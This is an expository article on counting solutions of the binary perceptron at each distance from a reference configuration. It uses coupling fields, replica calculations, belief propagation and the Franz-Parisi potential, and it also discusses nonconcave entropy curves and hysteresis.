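# How the number of good neural-network solutions changes with distance from a reference point

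## Weights, solutions and the entropy that counts them

An artificial neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. Training searches for weights that make the network give the right output on a set of examples. Usually many different settings of the weights work, often astronomically many, and since the 1980s physicists have counted them with mathematics first developed for disordered magnets. Later work counts the good settings at each distance from a chosen reference setting. It does this by adding a term to the equations, the coupling field, which favours settings close to the reference or far from it.

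A configuration is one complete setting of the network's N weights, which is a point in N-dimensional space. A solution is a configuration that classifies every training example correctly. Solutions are usually a tiny fraction of all configurations but still huge in number.

### The binary perceptron

The standard test case is the binary perceptron, which mathematicians also call the Ising perceptron. It is a single artificial neuron with N inputs and N weights, and each weight W_i is either +1 or -1. Given an input pattern ξ, the neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sign of the total:

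output = sign(W_1 ξ_1 + W_2 ξ_2 + … + W_N ξ_N)

The training set holds P patterns with random entries (coin-flip signs or Gaussian numbers), and each pattern is labeled +1 or -1. The important quantity for large networks is the constraint density α = P/N, which is 0.5 for a network with 1,000 weights and 500 patterns. The energy E(W) of a configuration W is the number of patterns it misclassifies, so a solution is a configuration with zero energy.

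To make the geometry easier to see, Huang, Wong and Kabashima (2013), in *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem*, reverse the sign of the label and of every entry in each pattern labelled -1. This leaves the condition on the weights unchanged. All labels are then +1, and a solution is a configuration whose weighted sum is positive for every pattern. The 2^N configurations are the corners of an N-dimensional cube. Each pattern cuts the cube through its centre and rules out the corners on one side, and the solutions are the corners left after all P cuts. A stricter version of the problem requires the weighted sum, divided by √N, to exceed some positive margin; here the margin is zero.

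### From errors to a probability distribution

Physicists describe a system with many possible states by giving each state a probability that falls with its energy. For the perceptron this Boltzmann distribution is

p(W) = exp(-βE(W)) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(-βE(W)) over all 2^N configurations, and β is the inverse of the temperature. At β = 0 (infinite temperature) errors cost nothing and all configurations are equally likely. As β grows, each extra error divides the probability by a larger factor.

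Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that a network with ten weights has 24 solutions among its 1,024 configurations and that the other 1,000 make one error each. At β = 0 the solutions together have a probability of 2.3 per cent. At β = 5 each faulty configuration contributes e^-5, or about 0.0067, to Z, and the share of the solutions rises to 78 per cent. At β = 10 it is 99.8 per cent. In the limit of zero temperature, where β goes to infinity, every faulty configuration contributes nothing and every solution contributes exactly 1. Z is then simply the number of solutions, and each solution has the same probability, 1/Z. A solution drawn from this uniform distribution is a typical solution. (If no solutions exist, the distribution settles on the configurations with the fewest errors.)

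### Why the count needs a logarithm

A random pattern rules out half of all configurations, because whenever W misclassifies it, -W classifies it correctly. P random patterns therefore leave an average of 2^N × 2^-P = 2^(N(1-α)) solutions. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.5, this is 2^500, or roughly 3 × 10^150. Adding ten weights and five patterns multiplies this number by 32.

The logarithm of such a number grows only in proportion to N, which is why the theory works with the entropy per weight,

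s = (1/N) ln Z

with Z the number of solutions. At fixed α it approaches a constant as the network grows. It starts at ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when there are no patterns and falls as patterns come in. Small differences in s are large differences in number: with N = 1,000, a gap of 0.01 is a factor of about 22,000, and with a million weights it is e^10,000. A group of solutions can therefore be enormous and still be a vanishing fraction of the total.

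The average number of solutions, calculated above, is a bad guide to the number in a typical network. If the patterns leave 2^(0.5N) solutions with probability 2^(-0.1N) and 2^(0.3N) otherwise, the average is about 2^(0.4N), even though almost every network has only 2^(0.3N). Something similar happens in the perceptron, whose solutions lean in a common direction that depends on the patterns. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) explains that unusual positions of the solutions' centre of mass dominate the average, so the typical count is exponentially smaller. Averaging ln Z instead of Z avoids this problem, but the calculation is much harder.

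### Overlap and distance

Two configurations W and W′ have the overlap

q = (W_1 W′_1 + W_2 W′_2 + … + W_N W′_N) / N

Each weight on which they agree adds 1 to the sum, and each on which they differ subtracts 1. If d is the fraction of weights that differ (the Hamming distance divided by N), then q = 1 - 2d, or d = (1 - q)/2.

Suppose N = 10, W consists of ten +1s, and W′ is the same except for -1s in the second, fifth and ninth places. Seven weights agree and three differ, so the sum of the products of corresponding weights is 4, the overlap is 0.4 and the distance is 0.3. There are 120 ways to choose which three weights differ, so there are 120 configurations at this distance from W.

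| Weights that differ | Overlap q | Distance d | Configurations at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 210 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 252 |

Beyond d = 0.5 the number of configurations falls symmetrically, down to the single opposite configuration at d = 1. In a large network, nearly all configurations are near d = 0.5. With N = 1,000, more than 99.8 per cent of them differ from a given one in between 45 and 55 per cent of their weights. As N grows, the logarithm of the number of configurations at distance d, divided by N, tends to -d ln d - (1 - d) ln(1 - d). At d = 0.3 this limit is 0.611, while the exact value is 0.479 for ten weights and 0.607 for a thousand, so the theory's formulas apply to large networks. The number of configurations at a given distance is also an upper limit on the number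 of solutions there.

### What spin glasses have to do with it

A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atoms act on one another with random signs. In the simplest model, each of N spins s_i points up (+1) or down (-1), and the energy is minus the sum of J_ij s_i s_j over all pairs. The couplings J_ij are random numbers that stay fixed in a given sample. A pair lowers the energy if its spins agree and its coupling is positive, or if they differ and its coupling is negative. With three spins and three negative couplings, at least two spins must point the same way, so at least one pair always raises the energy. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, call this frustration and describe how the methods physicists developed to handle it carried over to optimisation and neural networks.

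Weights take the place of spins, the random patterns take the place of the frozen couplings, and the number of errors is the energy. The system is also frustrated, because turning one weight from +1 to -1 raises the weighted sum for some patterns and lowers it for others. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give a longer list of such correspondences for modern networks. They warn that the noise in ordinary gradient training depends on the weights and the data, and that such training need not settle into a Boltzmann distribution. This doesn't affect the counting of solutions, which uses the distribution only to organise a sum, but it does mean that the solutions training finds need not look like typical ones.

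The main import from spin glasses is the replica method, a way to average ln Z over the random patterns. It starts from the identity

ln Z = limit, as n goes to 0, of (Z^n - 1)/n

If n is a whole number, Z^n is the partition function of n copies (replicas) of the network, all given the same patterns. This form makes it feasible to average over the patterns, and the result depends on the copies only through their overlaps with one another. The last step extends a formula derived for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on to the limit where n goes to zero. The method doesn't guarantee that this step is valid, so mathematicians treat its results as conjectures. The calculation also requires a guess about the pattern of overlaps. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, gives every pair of copies the same overlap q. Giorgio Parisi's theory of replica symmetry breaking covers the cases where that guess fails.

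### Random labels and labels from a teacher

So far we have assumed nothing about where the labels come from. In the random-label setting, which physicists also call storage, each label is set by a coin flip. There is no rule to learn, so the only question is how many labels the network can memorise.

In the teacher-student setting, a second perceptron, the teacher, supplies the labels. Its weights are also +1 and -1, and they are hidden from the student. Because the labels now follow a rule, a solution can be tested on new patterns. In a large network, its error rate on these patterns is arccos(R)/π, where R is its overlap with the teacher. This rate is one half when R = 0 and zero when R = 1.

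With a teacher, there is always at least one solution, because the teacher is itself a solution. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) describes a threshold in α below which there are exponentially many solutions and no way to tell which one is the teacher. Above the threshold, the teacher is, with high probability, the only solution. For the binary perceptron, *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) gives this threshold as α = 1.249. The message-passing algorithm analysed there needs more patterns than this, and finds the teacher only once α reaches 1.493.

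### The storage capacity

With random labels, solutions cease to exist above a value of α called the storage capacity. This capacity is at most 1, because N one-bit weights cannot store more than N random one-bit labels. The average number of solutions, 2^(N(1-α)), also falls to 1 at α = 1. An earlier replica calculation by Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida suggested a capacity of 4/π, about 1.27, which cannot be right because it exceeds this limit.

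Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, resolved this. They allowed one step of replica symmetry breaking and found that the capacity is the point at which the replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero. That entropy is

s = -ψ(1 - q)/2 + ⟨ln(2 cosh(√ψ z))⟩ + α ⟨ln H(z √(q/(1 - q)))⟩

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable, the angle brackets are averages over z, and H(x) is the probability that z exceeds x. The quantity q is the overlap between two typical solutions, and ψ is an auxiliary quantity; both take the values at which s is stationary. Without patterns, q and ψ are zero and s = ln 2, as expected. Keeping them at zero for positive α gives (1 - α) ln 2, the misleading average from before, so the correction to that average comes entirely from the solutions leaning in a common direction.

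The entropy vanishes at α ≈ 0.833. Krauth and Mézard checked this value with a rough geometrical argument. Gardner had already worked out the case where the weight vector can be any point on a sphere, and the solutions fill some fraction of the sphere's surface. At α = 0.85 that fraction has shrunk to about 2^-N, so the solution region would contain about one of the cube's 2^N corners. Simulations of small networks at the time gave a slightly lower value, 0.75 ± 0.05.

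At capacity, the overlap q is still only about 0.56, so two typical solutions differ in about 22 per cent of their weights even as the last solutions vanish. On the sphere, where the capacity is 2, the solutions instead converge to a single point.

The proof took more than three decades. The natural approach is the second-moment method, which uses the fact that if the average of Z² is at most C times the square of the average of Z, then solutions exist with probability at least 1/C. This fails when applied directly, because a few rare sets of patterns dominate both averages. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, first ran an iterative algorithm that approximates the centre of the solution set, then counted only configurations in a suitable position relative to that centre. This showed that at every α below the predicted value, solutions exist with a probability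 that stays above zero as N grows. Later theorems on the sharpness of the threshold raised that probability to one in the limit of large N. Huang proved that no solutions exist above the predicted value.

Each result depended on the numerical condition that a certain explicit function has its maximum where plots suggest. Shmalo (2026) completed the proof in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* by verifying both conditions with interval arithmetic, in which the computer carries guaranteed error bounds through every step. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both Gaussian and random-sign patterns.

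The entropy per weight determines how many solutions there are, but not whether they are concentrated in one region of the cube or spread across it. Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that nearly all of them are isolated. To see how solutions are arranged relative to one another, one has to count them at each distance from a fixed point.

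## Adding a field that pulls weights towards a reference or pushes them away

Checking every configuration at a given distance from the reference is possible only in the smallest networks. With N = 1,000, about e^607 configurations lie at d = 0.3. The standard method instead lets the distance vary and makes configurations near the reference more or less likely than distant ones. One can then infer the number of solutions at each distance from how far the distribution moves.

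Call the reference W*. It can be any fixed configuration and need not be a solution. Start from the uniform distribution over solutions and multiply the probability of each solution W by the factor

exp(x (W_1 W*_1 + W_2 W*_2 + … + W_N W*_N))

and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The number x is the coupling field. Each weight on which W and W* agree contributes e^x to the factor, and each weight on which they differ contributes e^-x. One extra agreement therefore makes a solution e^(2x) times as likely, which at x = 1 is about 7.4 times. A positive field favours solutions near the reference, a negative field favours distant ones, and x = 0 brings back the uniform distribution.

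### From the field to the entropy curve

The sum in the exponent is N times the overlap q between W and W*. All solutions with the same overlap thus get the same factor, e^(Nxq). If e^(N s(q)) is the number of solutions with overlap q, the partition function is

Z(x) = Σ_W exp(x Σ_i W_i W*_i) = Σ_q exp(N [s(q) + xq])

where the sum over W includes only solutions. The sum over q has only N + 1 terms, one for each possible overlap, but the terms differ from one another by factors that are exponential in N. The largest term therefore determines the logarithm. With f(x) = (1/N) ln Z(x),

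f(x) = max over q of [s(q) + xq]

The error in this step is at most ln(N + 1)/N, or 0.007 for a network with a thousand weights.

At the maximum, the bracket has zero slope, so ds/dq = -x. A small change in x also shifts the best q slightly, but the bracket is flat there and the shift makes no first-order difference to f. This gives

q = df/dx and s = f - xq

Computing f over a range of fields x is therefore enough to draw the entropy curve. The slope of f at x gives an overlap q, and subtracting xq from f gives the entropy s at that overlap. This conversion of f into s is a Legendre transform.

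Since d = (1 - q)/2, the overlap falls by 2 for every unit increase in distance, and the slope of the entropy curve in terms of distance is

ds/dd = 2x

When x is positive, the distribution settles at distances below the peak of the curve, where the number of solutions rises with distance, and when x is negative, it settles at distances above the peak, where the number falls. At x = 0 it settles at the peak, the distance at which nearly all solutions lie.

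This formula holds because two effects cancel where the slope is 2x. Allowing one more weight to differ from the reference multiplies the number of solutions there by e^(2x), and the field divides the probability of each solution by the same factor. Closer to the reference, the number of solutions grows faster than the penalty, and farther away it grows more slowly, so the probability concentrates around the point where the slope is 2x.

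### A network with no patterns to learn

Without patterns every configuration is a solution, and the weights are independent of one another. Each weight contributes e^x + e^-x to the partition function, so

f(x) = ln(2 cosh x), q = tanh x, d = 1/(1 + e^(2x))

and the Legendre transform gives

s = -d ln d - (1 - d) ln(1 - d)

This is the large-N limit of the direct count of configurations at distance d, as it should be.

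| Field x | Overlap q | Distance d | Entropy s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.119 | 0.365 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.269 | 0.582 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| -0.5 | -0.462 | 0.731 | 0.582 |
| -1 | -0.762 | 0.881 | 0.365 |

With ten weights and x = 1, the reference gets the factor e^10, about 22,000. Each of the ten configurations that differ from it in one weight gets e^8, about 2,980, which adds up to 29,800. The 45 configurations that differ in two weights add up to 18,200. One difference is therefore the most likely outcome, with 38 per cent of the probability. Each additional difference divides a configuration's factor by e^2, about 7.4. The number of configurations grows by more than that from zero differences to one, where it is multiplied by 10, but by less from one to two, where it is multiplied by 4.5.

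In a large network, the spread around the favoured distance is small. With N = 1,000 and x = 1, a configuration drawn from the distribution differs from the reference in about 119 weights, give or take ten.

### Random patterns and an upper limit

Now add P = αN random patterns. On average they leave a share 2^(-αN) of the configurations at every distance from W*. The logarithm of the average number of solutions at distance d, divided by N, is therefore

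s_ann(d) = -d ln d - (1 - d) ln(1 - d) - α ln 2

Physicists call this the annealed entropy because it averages Z over the patterns before taking the logarithm. Its curve has the same shape as the curve without data, shifted down by α ln 2.

The true curve cannot lie above the annealed curve in a typical large network. Where s_ann is negative, the average number of solutions is exponentially small, so the probability that even one exists is too. At α = 0.5, the annealed curve is positive only for d between about 0.11 and 0.89. A network with 1,000 weights and 500 random patterns therefore almost never has a solution that differs from a configuration chosen in advance in much fewer than 110 weights. The curve reaches zero at a field of about 1.05. For stronger fields, the formula gives negative entropies, which correspond to no solutions.

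The table gives the annealed limits for the four constraint densities that Huang and colleagues examined in their 2013 work on the binary perceptron.

| Constraint density α | Annealed entropy at the peak | Distances where solutions can exist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.198 | 0.556 | 0.031 to 0.969 |
| 0.495 | 0.350 | 0.108 to 0.892 |
| 0.693 | 0.213 | 0.186 to 0.814 |
| 0.792 | 0.144 | 0.238 to 0.762 |

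These limits allow solutions over too wide a range of distances. At the storage capacity, α ≈ 0.833, where the last solutions disappear, the annealed entropy at the peak is still 0.116 and the formula allows solutions from d = 0.26 to d = 0.74.

The excess arises because nearby configurations tend to succeed or fail together with the reference. Take the configurations at d = 0.119, whose overlap with the reference is 0.762, and add one new pattern. Let z be the reference's weighted sum for that pattern, divided by √N. The same quantity for the nearby configurations clusters around 0.762z, so about 88 per cent of them satisfy the pattern if z = 1, but only 12 per cent if z = -1. These shares average one half, the value used in the annealed calculation. But a solution has to satisfy every pattern, so the shares multiply, and one pattern of each kind leaves 10.6 per cent of the configurations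 instead of the 25 per cent the annealed formula gives.

Averaging the logarithm of the share over z shows that each of the first few patterns typically leaves about 33 per cent of the configurations at this distance. At d = 0.5 the overlap with the reference is zero, and each of the first few patterns leaves very nearly half. The annealed formula therefore fails first on the flanks of the curve. As more patterns are added, it also fails at the peak, because the surviving solutions tend to point in a common direction.

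### Replica curves for an arbitrary reference

A typical network requires the average of ln Z(x), and Huang and colleagues calculated it with the replica method, coupling every copy of the network to W*. Under replica symmetry the result is

f(x) = -ψ(1 - Q)/2 + ⟨ln(2 cosh(√ψ z + x))⟩ + α ⟨ln H(z √(Q/(1 - Q)))⟩

Here Q is the overlap between two solutions drawn at the same field, and q is the overlap with the reference. The other symbols mean the same as in Krauth and Mézard's entropy, and the two formulas coincide at x = 0. The patterns act on each weight like a random push √ψ z towards +1 or -1, and the field adds a steady push x towards the reference.

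Q and ψ have to satisfy two equations at once:

Q = ⟨tanh²(√ψ z + x)⟩

ψ = α/(1 - Q) × ⟨(G(u)/H(u))²⟩, with u = z √(Q/(1 - Q))

where G is the Gaussian density. In practice one starts with a guess for Q, computes ψ from it, computes a new Q from ψ, and repeats until the values settle. The overlap with the reference then follows from q = ⟨tanh(√ψ z + x)⟩, and the entropy from s = f - xq. Each value of x yields one point on the curve.

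W* does not appear in any of these formulas. Reversing the sign of a weight and of the corresponding entry in every pattern leaves all the weighted sums unchanged and the patterns just as random. Doing this wherever W* is -1 turns W* into the configuration of all +1s, so every reference chosen without looking at the patterns has the same curve. The curve is also symmetric about d = 0.5, because distance d from W* is distance 1 - d from -W*, and -W* has the same curve as W*.

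### Checking the curves on single networks

The replica formula describes an infinitely large network averaged over all pattern sets. Huang and colleagues compared it with particular networks of finite size, using belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm.

The algorithm keeps two numbers for every pair of a weight and a pattern. One describes how strongly weight i leans towards +1 when pattern a is left out of account:

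h_(i→a) = x W*_i + the sum of u_(b→i) over all patterns b other than a

The other, u_(b→i), describes how strongly pattern b pushes weight i towards +1, given how the remaining weights currently lean. Calculating it exactly would require summing over all settings of those weights. But the weighted sum of many nearly independent weights is close to Gaussian, so the function H can give the probability that the pattern is classified correctly from the sum's mean and variance alone. The first formula leaves out pattern a so that a's own influence doesn't return to it as if it were independent evidence.

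The algorithm starts the numbers at random values and updates them until they stop changing. Another formula then combines them into f(x) for that particular set of patterns. A run takes on the order of N² operations, although the count it estimates is exponential in N.

Huang and colleagues ran the algorithm on networks with 1,001 weights and 198, 495, 694 or 793 patterns, and averaged each case over 20 random pattern sets. They used the configuration of all +1s as the reference, and other references gave the same behaviour. The results fell on the replica curves. Each curve is bell-shaped, rising from the smallest distance at which solutions exist to a peak and then falling to the largest. As α increases, the bell becomes lower and narrower. The annealed curve roughly matches the others near the peak at low α and lies well above them at high α.

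The agreement is good evidence that a single network with a thousand weights behaves like the average in the limit of infinite size. It is weaker evidence that the solution counts are correct, because the message-passing equations also assume replica symmetry and nobody can list the solutions of a network this large. Mathematicians have since proved that the replica entropy for x = 0 vanishes at the correct α, which makes a serious error in these curves unlikely.

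Measuring distances from an arbitrary reference W* shows how much room the patterns leave in the cube as a whole, but little about the surroundings of any particular solution, since two solutions at the same distance d from W* may be close together or far apart.

### Distance penalties and real-valued weights

In machine learning it is more common to write a penalty on the squared distance from a reference, with strength γ:

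exp(-(γ/2) Σ_i (W_i - W*_i)²)

For weights of +1 or -1, this penalty is equivalent to the coupling field. Every W_i² equals 1, so the sum of squared differences is 2N - 2Nq and the penalty becomes e^(-γN) e^(γNq). The first factor is the same for all configurations, so rescaling removes it and leaves a linear field with x = γ. Zou and Huang (2020), in *Data-driven effective model shows a liquid-like deep learning*, added such a distance-dependent term to a Boltzmann distribution they had fitted to the binary weights of trained deep networks.

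For real-valued weights, the equivalence still holds on a sphere, where the sum of the W_i² is fixed, because the squared distance is still a constant minus 2Nq. If the weights are free to grow, the squared distance depends on their length as well as their overlap with W*, and a negative γ can make the construction meaningless.

Suppose a single real weight w must be positive to classify its pattern, and the reference is w* = 1. With γ = 1, the distribution is a bell curve centred on 1 and cut off at zero, and its total is finite. With γ = -1, it is proportional to exp((w - 1)²/2), which grows without limit as w increases, so its total is infinite and it cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution. Every real-valued perceptron with zero margin has this problem, because doubling all the weights of a solution gives another solution. A linear field has the same problem when x is positive,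 because e^(xw) also grows without limit.

A repulsive field can push real-valued weights off to infinity. To prevent this, one can keep the weights on a sphere, confine them to a bounded range, or add a term exp(-(λ/2) Σ_i W_i²) that penalises large weights. The penalty works as long as it is stronger than the repulsion, that is, for γ above -λ. An attractive quadratic term needs no such measure, because it already makes distant configurations improbable. Binary weights don't need one either, because they are already bounded.

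### The origin of the method in spin-glass physics

Physicists developed the method to study how glasses get stuck. A glass's frozen states have no visible order to tell them apart, so Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi compared the system with a copy of itself. In *Recipes for metastable states in Spin Glasses* (1995), they drew a reference configuration from the Boltzmann distribution at one temperature. They then calculated how much the free energy (-T ln Z, where T is the temperature) rises when a second copy is held at a fixed overlap with the reference. The second copy has the same random couplings but may have a different temperature. The increase as a function of the overlap is now called the Franz-Parisi potential. They took the function from two preprints that Parisi had written in 1994, and improved on earlier work with Miguel Virasoro in which the copies influenced each other symmetrically.

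*Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) describes the potential as a large-deviation function, meaning it gives the exponential rate at which the probability of an overlap falls as the number of spins N grows. If the potential per spin is V(q), the probability that a free copy at temperature T has overlap q with the reference is about e^(-NV(q)/T).

Franz and Parisi calculated the potential for the spherical p-spin model, in which the energy is a sum of randomly weighted products of p real-valued spins. When both copies are at high temperature, the potential only rises with the overlap. Below a certain temperature, it has a second minimum at high overlap, where the second copy stays trapped in the same state as the reference. The height of this minimum gives the number of such states. If there are e^(NΣ) equally likely states, a free copy ends up in the reference's state with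 probability e^(-NΣ), so holding it there raises the free energy by TΣ per spin. *Glasses and aging* (2020) describes using this free-energy difference to estimate the number of states in simulated liquids.

They also checked that the minimum had a physical meaning. In a related model, they took a system in equilibrium at temperature 0.804, changed the temperature to 0.673, and solved the equations for its later motion. The system's overlap with its starting point approached 0.646, the position of the minimum.

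In this first version, Franz and Parisi fixed the overlap directly. In *Phase diagram of glassy systems in an external field* (1996), they replaced the constraint with a field that favours overlap with the reference, and noted that a Legendre transform connects the two versions. For the perceptron at zero temperature, all solutions have the same energy, so fixing the overlap only lowers the entropy. The potential with its sign reversed is then an entropy curve of the kind discussed here, except that the reference is itself a typical solution.

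### Jumps, hysteresis and the missing part of the curve

Converting between f and s works only if the entropy curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere. The annealed curve is always concave, because its second derivative is -1/(d(1 - d)). When the reference is a solution, the entropy curve can fail to be concave.

As a simplified case, suppose the reference is a solution and the number of solutions at all other distances follows the annealed formula for α = 0.5. The curve then has a single point with zero entropy at d = 0, a gap without solutions up to d = 0.11, and the usual dome beyond it. The maximum of s + xq is either at the reference, where it equals x, or on the dome, where it equals ln(2 cosh x) - 0.347. The two values are equal at x = 0.441.

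For slightly weaker fields, the distribution is concentrated on the dome at d = 0.293. With N = 1,000, there are about e^258 solutions at that distance, and the field makes each of them e^258 times less likely than the reference. For slightly stronger fields, nearly all the probability is on the reference. The distance therefore jumps from 0.293 to 0. No value of x concentrates the distribution between these distances, even though many solutions exist there, including about e^154 at d = 0.2.

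Applying the Legendre transform mechanically makes things worse, because it fills the hole with a straight line. In this example the line runs from the reference to the dome with slope 2 × 0.441. At d = 0.05 it gives an entropy of 0.044, which would mean e^44 solutions in a network with a thousand weights, but there are none. *Methods for calculating nonconcave entropies* (2010) explains that this happens because Legendre transforms produce only concave functions. The entropy always determines f, as *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) explains, but f determines only the concave envelope of the entropy, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below it.

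Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition; the boiling of water is another. In the p-spin model, Franz and Parisi found a whole line of these jumps as they varied the temperature and the field. The line ends at a critical point, and *Statistical mechanics of coupled supercooled liquids in finite dimensions* (2021) places that point, when both copies have the same temperature, at the temperature where the potential first loses its convexity. (The potential is a cost, so a dip in an entropy curve is a hump in the potential.)

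Near a jump, a system can stay for a long time in the less favourable of the two arrangements. In the simplified example, a sampler that starts on the dome stays there when x rises past 0.441, because the distances between the dome and the reference are even less favourable than the dome. A sampler that starts at the reference also stays there when x falls below 0.441. The overlap at a given field then depends on the history of the run, an effect called hysteresis.

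Franz and Parisi (1997), in *Effective potential in glassy systems*, looked for this effect in simulations of a liquid with particles of two sizes. They let two copies of the liquid attract each other, started them from independent positions and cooled them. The overlap stayed low. At the lowest temperature they made the two copies identical and then heated them. The overlap stayed high for a while, then fell sharply. At the same temperature and coupling, the copies could therefore be either similar or unrelated, depending on whether they had started out identical or independent.

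These copies had only 66 particles each, too few to show a true discontinuity. In a larger test with 512 particles, Franz and Parisi held one copy fixed and started the second with half of it near the first and half far from it. The whole liquid moved towards high overlap when the coupling was above about 0.9, and towards low overlap when it was weaker. They regarded the location of the transition as a rough estimate, but the two experiments together support the predicted jump.

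The perceptron behaves the same way when the distance is between two solutions. Huang and colleagues also counted the pairs of solutions at each distance, with a field acting on the overlap within a pair. *Landscape of solutions in constraint satisfaction problems* had earlier analysed the distances between solutions of graph-colouring problems. In the perceptron, at large α, the overlap jumps to 1 at a critical field, so the two members of the pair become the same solution. The branch of separate solutions persists as a metastable state up to a somewhat stronger field, called the spinodal point. Increasing the field step by step never produces the curve at short distances.

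For one family of models there is a proof of where the trouble comes from. Auffinger, El Alaoui and Sellke (2025), in *On the Discontinuous Breaking of Replica Symmetry and Shattering*, studied spin glasses with spins of +1 and -1 above their critical temperature. They wrote the Franz-Parisi potential, with the sign that makes it a log-count, as

F(h) - hq + β² ξ(q)

Here h is the field that produces overlap q with a reference chosen independently of the random couplings, F(h) is the corresponding free energy, and ξ(q) measures how similar the energies of two configurations are when their overlap is q. The first two terms are the same as f - xq, and Auffinger and colleagues proved that the field never causes a jump in that part. The last term appears because the reference comes from the Boltzmann distribution. Such a reference tends to have an unusually favourable energy, and configurations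 close to it tend to have favourable energies too, though less so. Only this term can break the concavity, because it is convex for positive overlaps. The theorem doesn't cover the perceptron, but it is consistent with the perceptron calculations, which give smooth curves for an arbitrary reference and problems near d = 0 when the reference is a solution.

One way to recover the hidden part is to include a factor whose exponent is quadratic in the overlap, such as exp(-(Nc/2)(q - q_0)²), where q_0 is a target overlap. (This differs from the squared distance between weights, which for binary weights is linear in the overlap.) If c is large enough to outweigh the upward curvature of s(q), the combined curve is concave and the field can reach every point on it. Subtracting the quadratic term from that curve then gives the true entropy. *Nonconcave entropies from generalized canonical ensembles*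 shows by direct calculation that this works for a model magnet whose entropy an ordinary field cannot recover.

Replica calculations can use a simpler method, fixing the distance d and searching for the field x. Huang and colleagues did this for pairs of solutions. The equation ds/dd = 2x holds at every smooth point of the curve, even one that is not the overall maximum. In the simplified example above, fixing d = 0.2 gives x = 0.693 and the correct entropy of 0.154, although a sampler in equilibrium at that field would be found at the reference.

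Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, did the same for curves around typical solutions. They fixed the overlap in the replica equations and solved for x with the secant method, which draws a straight line through the results for two values of x to estimate a better value, and repeats until the equations hold. The same x may occur at two different distances, one on each side of the point where the curvature changes sign. Scanning over d finds both, whereas scanning over x would find at most one.

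## What surrounds a typical solution

Here the reference W* is a typical solution. The coupling field works as before, but the curve now shows how many other solutions lie at each distance from W*. The order of the averages matters much more than for an arbitrary reference.

### Drawing the reference before counting

For a set of patterns with Z solutions, define

f(x) = (1/N) ⟨ (1/Z) Σ_W* ln Σ_W exp(x Σ_i W_i W*_i) ⟩

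where both sums run over solutions and the angle brackets average over the patterns. The inner sum and its logarithm describe the surroundings of one fixed W*. The outer sum then averages over all possible references, each with the same weight 1/Z. The field x appears only in the inner sum, so it has no influence on which reference comes up. The Legendre transform of f gives the Franz-Parisi entropy, the entropy curve around a typical solution.

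Huang and Kabashima needed two groups of replicas to calculate it, because the formula contains both a logarithm and a division by Z. Raising Z to the power n - 1 and letting n go to zero produces 1/Z, so n replicas represent the reference. Another m replicas represent the solutions around it, and letting m go to zero produces the logarithm. The field couples these m replicas to only one of the n reference replicas. In the resulting equations, the overlap between two typical solutions obeys the same conditions as in a network without a field, as expected if counting the solutions around the reference doesn't affect how the reference is drawn.

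It is easier to count all pairs of solutions at distance d, using

Z_pair(x) = Σ_W* Σ_W exp(x Σ_i W_i W*_i)

and taking the logarithm only at the end. But a solution with a million neighbours at that distance then enters the count a million times, and a solution without any doesn't enter it at all.

Suppose there are e^(0.3N) solutions. Of these, e^(0.2N) each have e^(0.15N) other solutions at distance d, and the rest have none. This gives e^(0.35N) pairs, an average of e^(0.05N) neighbours per solution. For N = 1,000 the average is e^50, although only one solution in e^100 has any neighbours at that distance. The Franz-Parisi entropy describes the typical solution, which in this example has no neighbours at distance d.

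The number of pairs of solutions at distance d puts an upper limit on how many solutions have a neighbour at that distance. If there are exponentially fewer such pairs than solutions, only an exponentially small share of solutions can have such a neighbour.

### Pairs of solutions

Huang and colleagues calculated the pair curve in 2013. For two configurations at distance d, the weighted sums for a random pattern are Gaussian variables with correlation 1 - 2d. Both are positive with probability 1/2 - θ/(2π), where θ = arccos(1 - 2d). The logarithm of the average number of pairs, divided by N, is therefore

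s_pair(d) = ln 2 - d ln d - (1 - d) ln(1 - d) + α ln(1/2 - θ/(2π))

At d = 0, this equals (1 - α) ln 2, the annealed entropy of single solutions, because each solution pairs only with itself.

This annealed formula fits the replica curve well at α = 0.198 but deviates from it at higher densities. Message passing on networks with 501 weights agreed with the replica results. The replica curve peaks at the typical distance between two solutions, which shrinks as α grows. At α = 0.82 this distance is about 0.22, but some pairs are as far apart as about 0.33.

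At short distances the curve falls steeply from its starting value and then rises again. Huang and colleagues defined a minimal distance as the point where the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. This distance was of order 0.001 or less for α below 0.5 and grew with α, apparently without a jump.

The annealed formula gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. Dividing the average number of pairs by the average number of solutions leaves

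(number of configurations at distance d) × (1 - θ/π)^P

neighbours per solution. This number is exponentially small at short distances and becomes exponentially large beyond the distances in the table.

| Constraint density α | Distance where neighbours reappear | Weights, in a network of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.198 | 0.00017 | 0.17 |
| 0.495 | 0.0020 | 2.0 |
| 0.693 | 0.0052 | 5.2 |
| 0.792 | 0.0079 | 7.9 |

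At α = 0.495, the annealed curve bends upwards until d ≈ 0.006, three times as far as the gap extends. In this approximation, a minimal distance based on curvature therefore overstates how isolated the solutions are.

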